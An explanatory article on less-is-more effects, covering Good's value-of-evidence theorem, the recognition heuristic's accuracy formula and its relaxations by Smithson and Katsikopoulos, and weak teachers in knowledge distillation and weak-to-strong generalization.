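# When less knowledge gives better predictions: formal less-is-more models and the evidence from machine learning

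## What does it mean for a predictor that knows less to beat one that knows more?

A less-is-more effect occurs when a predictor with less knowledge is more accurate on the same task than one with more. A predictor can be anything that answers questions with a right answer, such as a person guessing which of two cities is larger, a regression equation, or a neural network. The term "less-is-more effect" comes from the psychology of judgement. Statistics and machine learning have results that look similar, though they do not all have the same cause.

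In *Models of Ecological Rationality* (2002), the psychologists Goldstein and Gigerenzer described asking about a dozen Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio has more inhabitants. About two thirds of the Americans and all of the Germans correctly chose San Diego. All the Germans had heard of San Diego, but about half had never heard of San Antonio. Those who recognised only San Diego could get the right answer by choosing the name they recognised, a rule called the recognition heuristic.

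In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) trained a language model with 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) partly to imitate a second model, its teacher. They measured how much this improved accuracy on 15 benchmarks over ordinary training. A teacher of the same size produced a gain of 4.3%. A teacher with 8 billion parameters produced a gain of only 2.8%, although it was trained on just as much text and scored better on every measure they used.

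Neither case is strong evidence on its own. One has only a dozen respondents, enough for a demonstration, and in the other, Lu and Liu found their benchmark scores noisier than their other measures. The cases also differ because the less informed Germans gave better answers themselves, whereas the smaller teacher predicted worse than the larger one and only its student did better.

### Four meanings of "more knowledge"

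In the city task, knowing more means recognising more items. Goldstein and Gigerenzer treat recognition as all-or-none, so a name is either new to a person or not. A person may also have knowledge cues, meaning any further information that helps to compare two items, such as which city has the busier airport. The American students Goldstein and Gigerenzer tested over the years recognised about a fifth of the 100 largest German cities, and the German students recognised about half of the 100 largest American ones.

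For a statistical model, knowing more usually means using more features. For example, an equation that predicts house prices from floor area, age and street noise knows more than one that uses only floor area.

For a language model, knowing more tends to mean having more parameters or more training, and a model can have more of one but less of the other. Lu and Liu scored their models by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better. Their 8-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 12.8 after training on 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A model about a fifth of its size reached 12.1 after 50 billion tokens.

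In the last sense, knowing more means being trained on more accurate labels. A label is the answer that a model learns to give for an example. A small model can produce quite accurate labels on a narrow task and a large one can produce poor labels, so label accuracy must be measured separately.

These meanings also differ in whether the smaller body of knowledge is part of the larger. Someone who recognises sixty cities may recognise all fifty that another person does, and an equation with ten features can be reduced to one with three by giving the other seven zero weight. But an 8-billion-parameter model does not contain the 1.7-billion-parameter one. The two were trained separately, and the larger has no setting that makes it answer as the smaller would.

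### Why more knowledge should not hurt

The effect is puzzling because anyone with extra information could ignore it. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, quotes the statistician Leonard Savage on this point: "the person is free to ignore the observation." If ignoring information is always possible, the predictor who knows more should do at least as well as the one who knows less.

I. J. Good turned this into a short theorem in 1967. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why a probability based on more evidence is a better guide than one based on less. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts that Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note, Savage had proved one in 1954, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had published a closely related argument in 1931.

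Good's theorem states that an agent never lowers its expected utility by making a free observation before it chooses. The conditions, which Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, set out, are these:

- The observation costs nothing in money, time or lost opportunity.
- Making it does not affect the events on which the success of any option depends.
- The agent updates by conditionalization, so that its new probability for a hypothesis is its old probability for that hypothesis given what it has seen.
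- The agent then picks the option with the highest expected utility.

For the proof, let $H_i$ be the hypotheses, $u_{ij}$ the utility of option $j$ if $H_i$ is true, and $E_k$ the possible results of the observation. An agent that chooses at once gets the best single option, averaged over everything it might have seen:

$$\max_j \sum_k \sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E_k \mid H_i)\,u_{ij}$$

An agent that looks first can pick an option for each result separately:

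$$\sum_k \max_j \sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E_k \mid H_i)\,u_{ij}$$

The two expressions differ only in where the maximum is taken. In the second, the agent can still choose the same option after every result, so the second expression cannot be smaller than the first. It is larger unless one option is best whatever the agent sees. Ahmed and Salow compare this to letting every American state adopt whichever tax regime on a list suits it best. Total income cannot then be lower than under the best single regime for the whole country.

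### When a signal helps and when it harms

Suppose that an agent answers 100 questions, each with options A and B, and that A is right in 60 of them. With no further information, it should always choose A, which gives an accuracy of 60%. Now suppose it also receives a signal that points to the right option 80% of the time, both when A is right and when B is right. The left half of the table shows the counts for this signal, and the right half shows them for a signal that is right only 40% of the time.

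| | 80% signal points to A | 80% signal points to B | 40% signal points to A | 40% signal points to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is right | 48 | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| B is right | 8 | 32 | 24 | 16 |

When the good signal points to A, A is the better choice (48 against 8), and when it points to B, B is better (32 against 12). The agent follows the signal and gets 48 + 32 = 80 right. If it trusts the poor signal just as much, it follows that one too and gets 24 + 16 = 40 right, which is fewer than it would get with no signal.

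This example does not contradict the theorem, because an agent that knew the second signal's true reliability would choose A every time and keep its 60%. The harm comes entirely from misplaced trust. Always following the signal lowers accuracy whenever the signal is right less than 60% of the time, even if it is better than a coin toss. A signal that is right 55% of the time carries real information, but an agent that always follows it drops from 60% to 55%.

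Good's guarantee therefore holds by the agent's own probabilities. Ahmed and Salow point out that a racing tip may still mislead, so listening to it is better only "in expectation". Hosiasson's argument extends to actual winnings. In Torsell's reconstruction, a bettor faces a long series of bets, and if the bettor's probabilities equal the actual frequencies of the events, more evidence never reduces those winnings. That match between probabilities and frequencies is the condition to check when a predictor is judged on measured accuracy.

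Small departures from correct updating are enough to break the guarantee. In *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, Whitmeyer (2023) studied agents that distort the correct updated probability in some fixed way. He proved that, within that class, correct updating is the only rule under which more information never hurts in any decision and always helps in some. In one of his examples, an over-cautious agent moves its beliefs only half as far as it should. It starts by giving an event a 50% chance and can take a bet that pays 20 if the event happens and loses 30 if it does not, so the bet is worth taking when the probability is above 60%.

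A coarse signal puts the correct probability at either 0 or 75%. When it is 75%, a cautious agent, which updates too little, moves only to 62.5%. It still takes the bet, and it earns 5 on average over both cases. A finer signal splits the 75% case into 62.5% and 87.5%. When the correct probability is 62.5%, the agent moves only to 56.25% and wrongly declines, so its average falls to about 4.6. An agent that updates correctly earns 5 with either signal. The cautious agent does best with the coarse signal, but even the fine one is better than none, since without a signal it declines every bet and earns nothing.

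Philosophers have found exceptions that don't involve such sloppiness. Wheeler describes a two-player game in which a player's payoff falls from 2 to at most 1.5 when she learns the state of the world, because her opponent knows she has learned it and plays differently. He also shows that an agent who uses a range of probabilities instead of a single one may rationally refuse free information. Ahmed and Salow imagine someone glancing at an unmarked clock whose hand has 60 possible positions. The glance narrows the position only to within one place. If the hand points at 53, the viewer is left with 52, 53 and 54. Two of those are even, so the evidence favours "even" when the answer is odd, and likewise favours "odd" when the answer is even. This example depends on a disputed view of what someone learns from a glance. These exceptions have little bearing on the city task, where a city's population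 doesn't depend on who is guessing.

What remains are more ordinary ways for a real predictor to fall outside Good's conditions:

- The fuller predictor uses a different and worse procedure. Someone who recognises both cities cannot choose by recognition and has to fall back on whatever else she knows about them, which may be less reliable.
- It estimates from limited data. Good's agent starts with its probabilities in hand. A fitted model has to work out from a finite sample how much each feature counts, and each added feature is one more thing to get wrong.
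- Its model or its objective is wrong. The agent that trusts a 40% signal as if it were an 80% one has the wrong model; a network trained to continue text the way people write it, and then tested on whether its statements are true, has the wrong objective.
- The knowledge has to pass through a student that cannot use it. The proof is about an agent acting on its own information, and it offers no protection when that information counts only through its effect on another model's training.

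### Teachers, students and three comparisons

A teacher, also called a supervisor, is a model or person whose labels, answers or scores are used to train another model, called the student. In distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's outputs, often its full probability distribution. If the next word in a text is "Canberra", the true label is only that word. A teacher might give 80% to "Canberra", 15% to "Sydney" and a little to every other word, so the student also learns which errors are near misses.

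Lu and Liu trained their students on a weighted mixture of the two:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{truth}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{teacher}}$$

Here $L_{\text{truth}}$ is the usual penalty for giving the true next word a low probability, $L_{\text{teacher}}$ measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. When $\lambda = 0$, the teacher has no effect on the loss. Other experiments train the student only on the teacher's labels.

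A claim that a weak teacher "works" can be based on any of three comparisons, and a result in one implies little about the others.

**The student against its own teacher.** If a student trained on a weaker teacher's labels becomes more accurate than that teacher, the result is weak-to-strong generalization. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the standard test at OpenAI: they trained a small model on true labels, used its predictions to train a much larger one, and trained a second copy of the larger model on true labels as a ceiling. The student consistently beat its teacher and usually stayed below the ceiling. They report the fraction of the gap recovered:

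$$\frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

The student is the bigger model, so its win over the teacher is not a less-is-more effect, and the teaching may contribute little to it. In *Trust Functions* (2026), a teacher with 1 billion parameters scored 43.1%. Its 7-billion-parameter student scored 65.1% before any training on the task and 73.8% after training on true labels. By the formula, the student had recovered 72% of the gap before the teacher had taught it anything. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) tests a harder case, in which the student has exactly the same capacity and training rule as its teacher. Earlier explanations had given the student more capacity, stronger regularisation (a penalty that keeps a model from fitting its data too closely) or an early stop to its training.

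**A weak teacher's student against a strong teacher's student.** Lu and Liu's result with the 8-billion-parameter teacher is a comparison of this kind, but it does not generalise to every setting. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) paired six teachers with five students on a particle physics task, identifying what produced a spray of particles in a collider. A stronger teacher made every student more accurate. Some students of weak teachers still outperformed those teachers, so the first comparison favoured the student even though this one favoured the stronger teacher.

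Comparing a weak teacher's student with a student trained on true labels comes closest to Good's puzzle, since true labels look like strictly better information. In *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation*, Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues (2024) proved for a form of linear regression that a teacher which uses only some of the features can train a better student than true labels do, from the same number of examples. The experimental results are harder to interpret. All 30 jet-tagging students beat the same student trained without a teacher, and Lu and Liu found that even a teacher with 0.7 billion parameters, trained on less text than its student, raised benchmark accuracy by 1.3%. But the training of Lu and Liu's student put 80% of the weight on the true next words and added the teacher's outputs, so that student received more information than the one trained without a teacher.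 It also became slightly worse at predicting text.

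## When does recognising fewer items lead to more correct choices?

In the best-known model of a less-is-more effect, two people answer the same questions, one having heard of more of the items than the other, and a formula gives each person's expected score. The model involves no teacher and no training. In *The recognition heuristic*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (2011) describe the failed experiment that led to it. Their colleague Ulrich Hoffrage needed an easy and a hard set of questions, and assumed that German students would find questions about German cities easier than questions about American ones. The students did slightly better on the American cities. The group could not explain this for days, until Anton Kühberger pointed out that never having heard of a city is itself a clue to its size.

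The task has N items with different values on some criterion, such as population. Each question shows two items drawn at random, and the person picks the one she thinks has the higher value. She recognises n of the N items, and Goldstein and Gigerenzer assume that she deals with each question in one of these ways:

- If she recognises neither item, she guesses and is right half the time.
- If she recognises exactly one, she follows the recognition heuristic and picks it. She is right with probability α, the recognition validity.
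- If she recognises both, she uses whatever else she knows about them and is right with probability β, the knowledge validity.

α is calculated from every possible pair in which she recognises only one item. If the recognised item has the higher value in R of these pairs and not in the other W, then α = R/(R + W).

### Building the accuracy formula

N items make N(N − 1)/2 pairs. Each of the n recognised items can meet each of the N − n unrecognised ones, which gives n(N − n) mixed pairs. The recognised items make n(n − 1)/2 pairs among themselves, and the unrecognised ones make (N − n)(N − n − 1)/2. Dividing each count by the total gives the share of questions of that kind, and multiplying each share by the chance of a right answer gives the expected accuracy:

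$$f(n) = \frac{2n(N-n)}{N(N-1)}\,\alpha \;+\; \frac{(N-n)(N-n-1)}{N(N-1)}\cdot\frac{1}{2} \;+\; \frac{n(n-1)}{N(N-1)}\,\beta$$

The first term covers pairs with one recognised item, the second covers pairs with none, and the third covers pairs with two. When n = 0, only the guessing term is left, so accuracy is 1/2. When n = N, only the knowledge term is left, so accuracy is β.

Goldstein and Gigerenzer illustrate the formula with three Parisian sisters who must take a school test on the 100 largest German cities. The youngest has never heard of Germany and recognises none of the cities. The middle sister recognises 50. When one of these is paired with one of the other 50, the city she recognises is larger in 80% of cases, so α = 0.8. The eldest recognises all 100. When either of the older two recognises both cities in a pair, she picks the larger one 60% of the time, so β = 0.6. The table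 shows how each sister would do on all 4,950 possible questions.

| | Youngest (n = 0) | Middle (n = 50) | Eldest (n = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with neither city recognised (50% right) | 4,950 | 1,225 | 0 |
| Pairs with one city recognised (80% right) | 0 | 2,500 | 0 |
| Pairs with both cities recognised (60% right) | 0 | 1,225 | 4,950 |
| Expected right answers | 2,475 | 3,347.5 | 2,970 |
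| Accuracy | 50% | 67.6% | 60% |

Although the middle sister's knowledge about the cities is no better than the eldest's, she answers more questions correctly because recognition can settle about half of her questions and none of the eldest's.

### Where accuracy peaks

It helps to follow what happens when someone who recognises n cities learns one more name. The new city forms a pair with each of the N − n − 1 cities she still doesn't know. She used to guess on those pairs and can now use recognition, so each is worth α − 1/2 more right answers than before. The new city also forms a pair with each of the n cities she already knew. Recognition used to settle those pairs and now she has to rely on knowledge, so each is worth α − β less. The expected number of right answers therefore changes by

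$$(N-n-1)\left(\alpha-\tfrac{1}{2}\right) - n(\alpha-\beta)$$

With the sisters' numbers this is 29.7 − 0.5n. Recognising the sixtieth name adds 0.2 right answers, the sixty-first removes 0.3, and each later name removes more than the one before. The hundredth removes 19.8, because 99 pairs are now decided by knowledge, which is right 60% of the time, instead of by recognition, which is right 80% of the time.

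Calculus gives the peak directly. Treating n as continuous, multiplying f(n) by N(N − 1) and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$2\alpha(N-2n) - \tfrac{1}{2}(2N-2n-1) + \beta(2n-1) = 0$$

and solving for n gives

$$n^* = \frac{(2\alpha-1)N + \tfrac{1}{2} - \beta}{4\alpha - 2\beta - 1}$$

For the sisters n* = 59.9, and someone who recognises 60 cities scores 68.1%.

Since n has to be a whole number, a peak between N − 1/2 and N would not help anyone: full recognition would still give the best score available. A less-is-more effect needs the peak to lie below N − 1/2, so that N − 1 or some smaller number beats N. Subtracting n* from N − 1/2 and simplifying gives

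$$N - \tfrac{1}{2} - n^* = \frac{2(N-1)(\alpha-\beta)}{4\alpha-2\beta-1}$$

Suppose that α and β are both at least 1/2. If α is larger than β, the numerator and denominator of this fraction are both positive, and the peak lies below N − 1/2. If the two are equal and above 1/2, the peak lies exactly at N − 1/2, and recognising N − 1 items is as good as recognising all of them. If α is smaller than β, the curve either peaks beyond N − 1/2 or has no peak and rises throughout. No effect is possible unless α is larger, because the score f(n) is always a weighted average of 1/2, α and β. If neither 1/2 nor α exceeds β, no score can exceed β, which is the score for full recognition. *The less-is-more effect* (Katsikopoulos, 2010) states that, with perfect memory and constant validities, the effect occurs if and only if α > β.

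The condition determines whether there is an effect, but not how large it is. In the next table, β varies while N = 100 and α = 0.8 stay fixed.

| β | Best number to recognise | Accuracy there | Accuracy at n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 65.2% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 60 | 68.1% | 60% |
| 0.7 | 75 | 72.6% | 70% |
| 0.8 | 99 or 100 | 80% | 80% |

With no useful knowledge beyond recognition (β = 0.5), someone who recognises half the cities scores 15 percentage points higher than someone who recognises them all. At β = 0.7, the largest possible gain over recognising them all is less than 3 points. Katsikopoulos applied the formula to a grid of values for α and β between 0.55 and 1. Where a less-is-more effect occurred, the average gap was only about 2 points across all pairs of people in which the one who recognised more scored lower. He warns that his grid treats every combination of α and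 β as equally likely, which is surely not true of real tasks.

The condition α > β also does not mean that a person who knows less will generally beat one who knows more. In the sisters' case, anyone who recognises between 20 and 99 cities outscores the eldest, but anyone who recognises fewer than 20 does worse than she does. Someone who recognises 40 will also score lower than someone who recognises 60. If a test compares two people on the rising part of the curve, the one who recognises more cities should score higher, even though α > β.

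### Why accuracy cannot fall below one half

Smithson (2010), in *When less is more in the recognition heuristic*, rewrites the formula as a departure from guessing. In the notation used here it becomes

$$f(n) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{(2\alpha-1)\,n(N-n) + \left(\beta-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)n(n-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

If α and β are both at least 1/2, both terms in the numerator are zero or positive, so f(n) is at least 1/2 for every n. In this model, learning more names can then reduce a person's advantage over guessing, but it can't make her less accurate than if she had guessed every time.

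The expected score can fall below one half only if recognition or knowledge favours the wrong item more often than the right one. If α were 0.4 and β were 0.5, someone who recognised 50 of 100 items and always chose a recognised item over an unrecognised one would score about 45%. Goldstein and Gigerenzer note that where recognition goes with low values, the sensible rule is to choose the unrecognised item. That would turn the 0.4 into 0.6 and raise the score above one half.

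### What the model assumes

The result depends on the following assumptions:

- The questions are a random sample of pairs from a definite set. The recognition validity is an average over that set, and a hand-picked pair can easily be an exception to it. When Gigerenzer and Goldstein asked audiences outside the United States whether Detroit or Milwaukee was larger, some people chose Milwaukee without ever having heard of it, because they suspected a trick question.
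- Recognition memory is perfect. A person recognises every item she has come across and no others.
- Recognition is all-or-none.
- She always follows recognition when she recognises exactly one item, even if the facts she knows about that item suggest that it ranks low.
- She guesses when she recognises neither item, and her guesses are right half the time.
- The validities α and β stay the same however many items she recognises, although Smithson shows that neither has to.
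- Once she recognises both items, recognition no longer helps her to choose between them.

The effect is possible because the eldest sister, who recognises all 100 cities, loses the recognition cue. If she could ignore having heard of 50 of them, as Savage's remark supposes, she could copy the middle sister and score at least as well. But she can't tell which 50 to ignore, because nothing in the model lets her remember which names she would have overheard at a party and which she knows only from a textbook. Katsikopoulos writes that "different amounts of information may lead to different processing."

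To work out the size of the loss, suppose that the eldest sister gets a list of the 50 names the middle sister knows, and that her own knowledge is right 60% of the time whether both cities in a pair are on the list or neither is. On the 2,500 pairs with one city on the list, she picks the listed city and is right 80% of the time. On the other 2,450 she uses her own knowledge. She can now expect 3,470 right answers, or 70.1%, compared with the middle sister's 67.6%. With the cue restored, more knowledge is better again, as Good's theorem would lead one to expect. Without the list, the eldest sister recognises every name the middle sister does and 50 more, but she lacks the middle sister's information about which cities people tend to talk about.

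People who recognise both items may still get some information from recognition. Gigerenzer and Goldstein describe a related rule, the fluency heuristic, in which someone who has heard of both items chooses the one whose name she recognises faster. Any success this brings would count towards β in the formula. A person who is good at judging how familiar each name is would therefore have a higher β, and less accuracy to lose from hearing of more cities.

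In a mixed pair, all the facts she knows are about the city she recognises. She has nothing to compare them with, because she has never heard of the other city, so the assumption that she always follows recognition is less strange than it may seem.

### Where recognition validity comes from

If people came to recognise names at random, α would be about 0.5, and choosing the recognised item would be no better than guessing. Goldstein and Gigerenzer explain its higher value by a mediator that links the criterion to the person's memory. She cannot look up the criterion, such as a city's population, during the test, but she does come across the mediator, such as newspaper mentions of the city, which reflects the criterion. Large cities get into the news more often, and people are more likely to remember names that they meet often.

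They measured each link for the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. For the mediator, they counted the *Chicago Tribune* articles from January 1985 to July 1997 that mentioned each city together with Germany (Berlin had 3,484). For memory, they asked 67 Chicago residents which of the cities they had heard of. They then repeated this with American cities, the German weekly *Die Zeit* and 30 students in Salzburg.

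| Correlation between | German cities, *Chicago Tribune* | American cities, *Die Zeit* |
|---|---|---|
| Population and newspaper mentions | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Newspaper mentions and recognition | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Population and recognition | 0.60 | 0.66 |

In both countries, recognition correlated more strongly with newspaper coverage than with population. Essen, Dortmund and San Jose, for example, are large cities that got little coverage and had low recognition rates. If population affected recognition only through coverage, and all the relationships were linear, the correlation in the last row would be the product of the two above it. The products are 0.55 and 0.62, slightly below the measured 0.60 and 0.66. Press coverage could therefore account for most of the link between population and recognition, though one newspaper is an imperfect measure of everything people read and hear.

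Because α depends on this chain, it is specific to a particular question and group of people. Goldstein and Gigerenzer asked 20 residents of Berlin which items they recognised on ten topics. Their average recognition validity was 0.95 for the ten largest Indian cities, 0.85 for the ten highest mountains and 0.64 for the ten largest seas. The same memories can also help with one question but not another. For Swiss cities, Gigerenzer and Goldstein cite a recognition validity of 0.86 for questions about population and 0.51 for questions about distance from the centre of Switzerland. Newspapers have little reason to mention central cities more often.

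Forgetting can also help keep α useful. Schooler's *How Forgetting Aids Homo Ignorans* uses ACT-R, a computer model of human memory, to show that the recognition heuristic depends on forgetting to perform well. Someone who remembered every name she had ever come across would, after enough reading, recognise every item, like the eldest sister.

### The simulation with 83 German cities

The proof holds α and β fixed, but both change as a person learns one city after another. Goldstein and Gigerenzer therefore ran a simulation in which the real cities determined these validities. They ranked the 83 German cities by how many of 67 University of Chicago students had heard of them, and a program then learned the names in that order, starting with Munich and Berlin. They tested the program on all possible pairs after each new name. It still had perfect memory and followed recognition whenever it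 could.

In one version the program learned only the cities' names. Its accuracy began at chance, rose, and fell back to chance once it recognised all 83 cities and could no longer use recognition to choose between them. The curve was jagged because α changed with every city the program learned, but it had the same overall shape as the curve with fixed validities.

In other versions, the program also learned one, two or nine knowledge cues about each city it recognised. It used them through a strategy called Take The Best, which checks recognition first, then goes through the cues from most to least reliable and stops at the first one that favours one city over the other. Goldstein and Gigerenzer report that Take The Best is about as accurate as multiple regression on this task, so a weak method of combining cues is unlikely to explain the results.

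The first cue was whether a city had ever been an exposition site. With this cue, accuracy peaked at a slightly larger number of recognised cities, but it still fell beyond 58. The second cue was whether the city had a football team in the top German league. With both cues, the program was less accurate when it recognised all 83 cities and had both facts about each than when it recognised only 23.

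Recognition could beat these cues despite their high validities (0.91 and 0.87) because a cue's validity covers only the pairs that the cue can separate, while β covers every pair in which the program recognises both cities. If the exposition cue separated a fifth of those pairs, for instance, and the program guessed on the rest, β would be 0.2 × 0.91 + 0.8 × 0.5, or about 0.58.

Nine cues separate far more pairs, and using all nine made the curve much flatter. Goldstein and Gigerenzer suggest that perhaps no German citizen has this much relevant information. Even with all nine cues, the program scored lower when it recognised all 83 cities than it did at 24 smaller numbers of recognised cities.

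## Does the condition still hold when its assumptions are relaxed?

The rule that a less-is-more effect occurs exactly when α > β assumes that α and β stay constant as a person learns more names, and that her memory is perfect. If α and β can change, the effect can appear when α is smaller than β and fail to appear when α is larger. If memory is imperfect, the effect can appear even when recognition is no more accurate than knowledge.

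### When α and β change with each new name

Smithson demonstrates this with sets of ten items, which have true ranks from 1 (highest) to 10. A person recognises six of the ten. Her only other knowledge is a cue that puts the items in a partly wrong order, and she can use it on a pair only if she recognises both items.

In the first example she recognises items 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, and the cue puts the ten items in the order 1, 2, 8, 6, 5, 4, 10, 7, 3, 9. Among her six items the cue swaps only 4 and 5, so it is right on 14 of their 15 pairs and β = 0.933. Recognition is right on 17 of the 24 mixed pairs, so α = 0.708. She can expect to guess three of the other six pairs correctly, which brings her expected total to 34 out of 45, or 75.6%. If she recognised all ten items, she would use the cue on every pair and get only 30 right, or 66.7%, so less is more here even though α is well below β.

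In the second example she recognises items 1, 2, 3, 4, 9 and 10, and the cue reverses the order of the top five items but ranks every other pair correctly. Here α = 16/24 = 0.667 is larger than β = 9/15 = 0.6, but she scores 62.2% when she recognises these six items and would score 77.8% if she recognised all ten.

| | Pairs | First example: recognises 6 | First example: recognises 10 | Second example: recognises 6 | Second example: recognises 10 |
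|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both among her six items | 15 | 14 | 14 | 9 | 9 |
| One among her six | 24 | 17 | 14 | 16 | 20 |
| Neither among her six | 6 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Expected right answers | 45 | 34 | 30 | 28 | 35 |

The old rule fails because β measures the cue's accuracy only on the pairs she knows now, and the cue may be more or less accurate on the pairs she hasn't learned yet. In the first example, β falls from 0.933 to 0.667 as she learns the last four names.

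The order in which she learns the names also matters. In the first example, α becomes 0.714 if she learns item 6 next, but drops to 0.524 if she learns item 10, because she now recognises the lowest item. β is 0.857 either way. If item 10 is the last name she learns, her score falls from 73.3% to 66.7% when she learns it. If the last name is item 3, her score rises from 64.4% to 66.7%.

### Comparing recognition and knowledge on the same questions

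In both examples, the first row of the table is the same before and after she learns the remaining names. Any gain or loss must come from the other two rows. Let c₁ be the cue's accuracy on pairs in which she now recognises one item, and c₀ its accuracy on pairs in which she now recognises neither. Her lead over someone who recognises everything and uses the same cue, in expected right answers, is

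$$n(N-n)(\alpha-c_1)+\frac{(N-n)(N-n-1)}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-c_0\right)$$

The first term is her gain from using recognition instead of the cue, and the second is her gain from guessing instead of the cue. The lead is 3 + 1 = 4 answers in the first example and −4 − 3 = −7 in the second.

If the knowledge cue is no worse than chance on pairs where she recognises neither item, c₀ is at least 1/2 and she can't do better by guessing than by using the cue. A less-is-more effect then requires α > c₁, which is Smithson's replacement for α > β. This means recognition must be more accurate than the knowledge cue on pairs where she recognises exactly one item. If the cue is equally accurate on every kind of pair, c₁ equals β and the condition is again α > β.

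Recognition must beat the cue on those pairs, but that may not be enough, since the gain must also outweigh the loss from guessing when neither item is recognised. In another of Smithson's examples, a person recognises five items out of ten. Recognition gets 22 of the 25 mixed pairs right, and the cue would get 20. On the ten pairs with no recognised item, guessing gets 5 right, and the cue would get 6. Overall, she gets 36 answers right, compared with 35 using the cue, and α (0.88) is again below β (0.9).

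The comparison to measure is α with c₁, because both numbers describe the same questions. β describes different questions, and it can be high simply because the pairs she knows are easy. But nobody can observe c₁ until she recognises the items. An experimenter would have to teach her the missing names and the facts that go with them, then ask the same questions again.

To find out how often the old rule fails, Smithson simulated sets of 20 items with various correlations between true rank, cue and order of learning. α was below β in about 5% to 43% of the cases that showed a less-is-more effect, depending on the correlations. With a weak cue, and with names learned in an order unrelated to rank, the effect still appeared by chance in 15% to 20% of runs. One person doing worse after learning more names is therefore weak evidence that recognition carries useful information.

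### When memory is imperfect

Katsikopoulos keeps the validities constant and relaxes the other assumption by letting memory make errors in both directions. In his model, a person has come across some of the items before ("experienced" items), and the rest are new to her. She recognises an experienced item with probability h (the hit rate) and a new item with probability f (the false-alarm rate, not the accuracy function f(n)). A is the accuracy of choosing an experienced item over a new one, and B is the accuracy of her knowledge when she has experienced both.

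Suppose that she has experienced one item of a pair. Four things can happen:

- She recognises only the experienced item, with probability h(1 − f). She chooses it and is right with probability A.
- She recognises both, with probability hf. With probability z she knows something favourable about the experienced item, such as that the city has an airport, and is right with probability A. Otherwise she guesses.
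- She recognises neither, with probability (1 − h)(1 − f), and guesses.
- She recognises only the new item, with probability (1 − h)f. She chooses it and is right with probability 1 − A.

If she has experienced both items, she has to recognise both to use her knowledge, and the model gives her a 50% chance otherwise. Averaging over these cases gives an effective accuracy for each kind of pair:

$$\alpha_e=\tfrac12+(h-f+hfz)\left(A-\tfrac12\right),\qquad \beta_e=\tfrac12+h^2\left(B-\tfrac12\right)$$

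The basic accuracy formula then applies, with these values in place of α and β and the number of experienced items in place of n. Provided A and B are above 1/2, a less-is-more effect occurs if either of two conditions holds:

$$f<\frac{Kh}{1-hz}\quad\text{where}\quad K=1-h\,\frac{B-\frac12}{A-\frac12},\qquad\text{or}\qquad f>\frac{h}{1-hz}$$

When the first condition holds, someone who has experienced only some of the items does better than someone who has experienced them all. With perfect memory (h = 1 and f = 0), the first condition reduces to A > B and the second cannot hold.

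With imperfect memory, a less-is-more effect no longer requires A to be larger than B. Suppose A = B = 0.8 and z = 0.5, with a hit rate of h = 0.64 and a false-alarm rate of f = 0.02, which Katsikopoulos took from an experiment on recognising names. The first limit is then 0.34, far above f. Out of 100 items, someone who has experienced 70 scores 64%, and someone who has experienced all 100 scores 62%. Forgetting limits the use of knowledge more than the use of recognition, because knowledge requires hits on both items in a pair and recognition requires only one. Someone who has experienced all 100 items gets two hits on just 41% of pairs.

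This result depends heavily on the assumption that she is right only half the time when she has experienced both items but forgotten one. Smithson questions this assumption because people may remember the higher-ranked item more often. For someone who has experienced all 100 items, such pairs make up 46% of the total. If she were right on more than about 64% of them, the effect in this example would disappear.

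The second condition leads to what Katsikopoulos calls the below-chance effect, in which someone with no experience beats someone with a little. It requires a memory whose false-alarm rate (f) is higher than its hit rate (h). A person with a little experience then tends to recognise the item she has never come across, and usually picks the wrong one if she relies on recognition. With A = B = 0.8, h = 0.37, f = 0.64 and z = 0.5, a person scores 50% with no experience and 48% after experiencing 30 items. Her score returns to 50% only at about 70 items, when her knowledge begins to make up for the errors that recognition causes.

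Such a memory is hard to find outside the laboratory. Katsikopoulos describes his choice of false-alarm rate, f = 0.64, as ad hoc. In the experiment that gave a hit rate of 0.37, participants were distracted by listening to numbers, and the false-alarm rate was only 0.11. Higher false-alarm rates, up to 0.84, come from experiments in which the new words closely fit the theme of a studied list.

Katsikopoulos also ran the model over a grid of values for all five parameters. It produced a less-is-more effect in about two thirds of the settings, but the effect was the below-chance kind in 37% of all settings. The grid also gave memories with more false alarms than hits as much weight as good ones. The more familiar kind, in which full experience is worse than partial experience, occurred in 29% of settings, compared with 50% under perfect memory. Under imperfect memory, the effects averaged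 0.01 in size, compared with 0.02 under perfect memory, and only about 5% of the imperfect-memory effects were larger than 0.05.

### A less-is-more effect without the recognition heuristic

In *Less-is-more effects without the recognition heuristic*, Beaman, Smith and colleagues (2010) replace the decision rule. The person in their model knows only whether each city she recognises is larger or smaller than the median city. If she recognises only one city of a pair, she chooses it if it is above the median and rejects it if it is below. If she recognises both, she chooses the one above the median, or guesses if both are on the same side. They call this rule LINDA, for limited information and differential availability.

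Suppose someone recognises the 25 largest and the 50 smallest of 100 cities, but none of the 25 in between. People do know some places for being small or remote, and Beaman and colleagues mention Alice Springs and towns with famous golf courses. She can expect to answer 4,037.5 of the 4,950 possible pairs correctly, or 81.6%. If she then learns the other 25 names, and that these cities are above the median, her expected score drops to 75.3%.

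The whole loss comes from the 625 pairs that match one of the 25 largest cities with one of the 25 new names. Before, she chose the city she knew to be large and was right every time. Now she knows that both are above the median, so she has to guess. When she didn't recognise the middle group, she could in effect sort the cities into three groups (large ones she recognised, ones she didn't recognise, and small ones she recognised), but now that she recognises every city she can sort them into only two.

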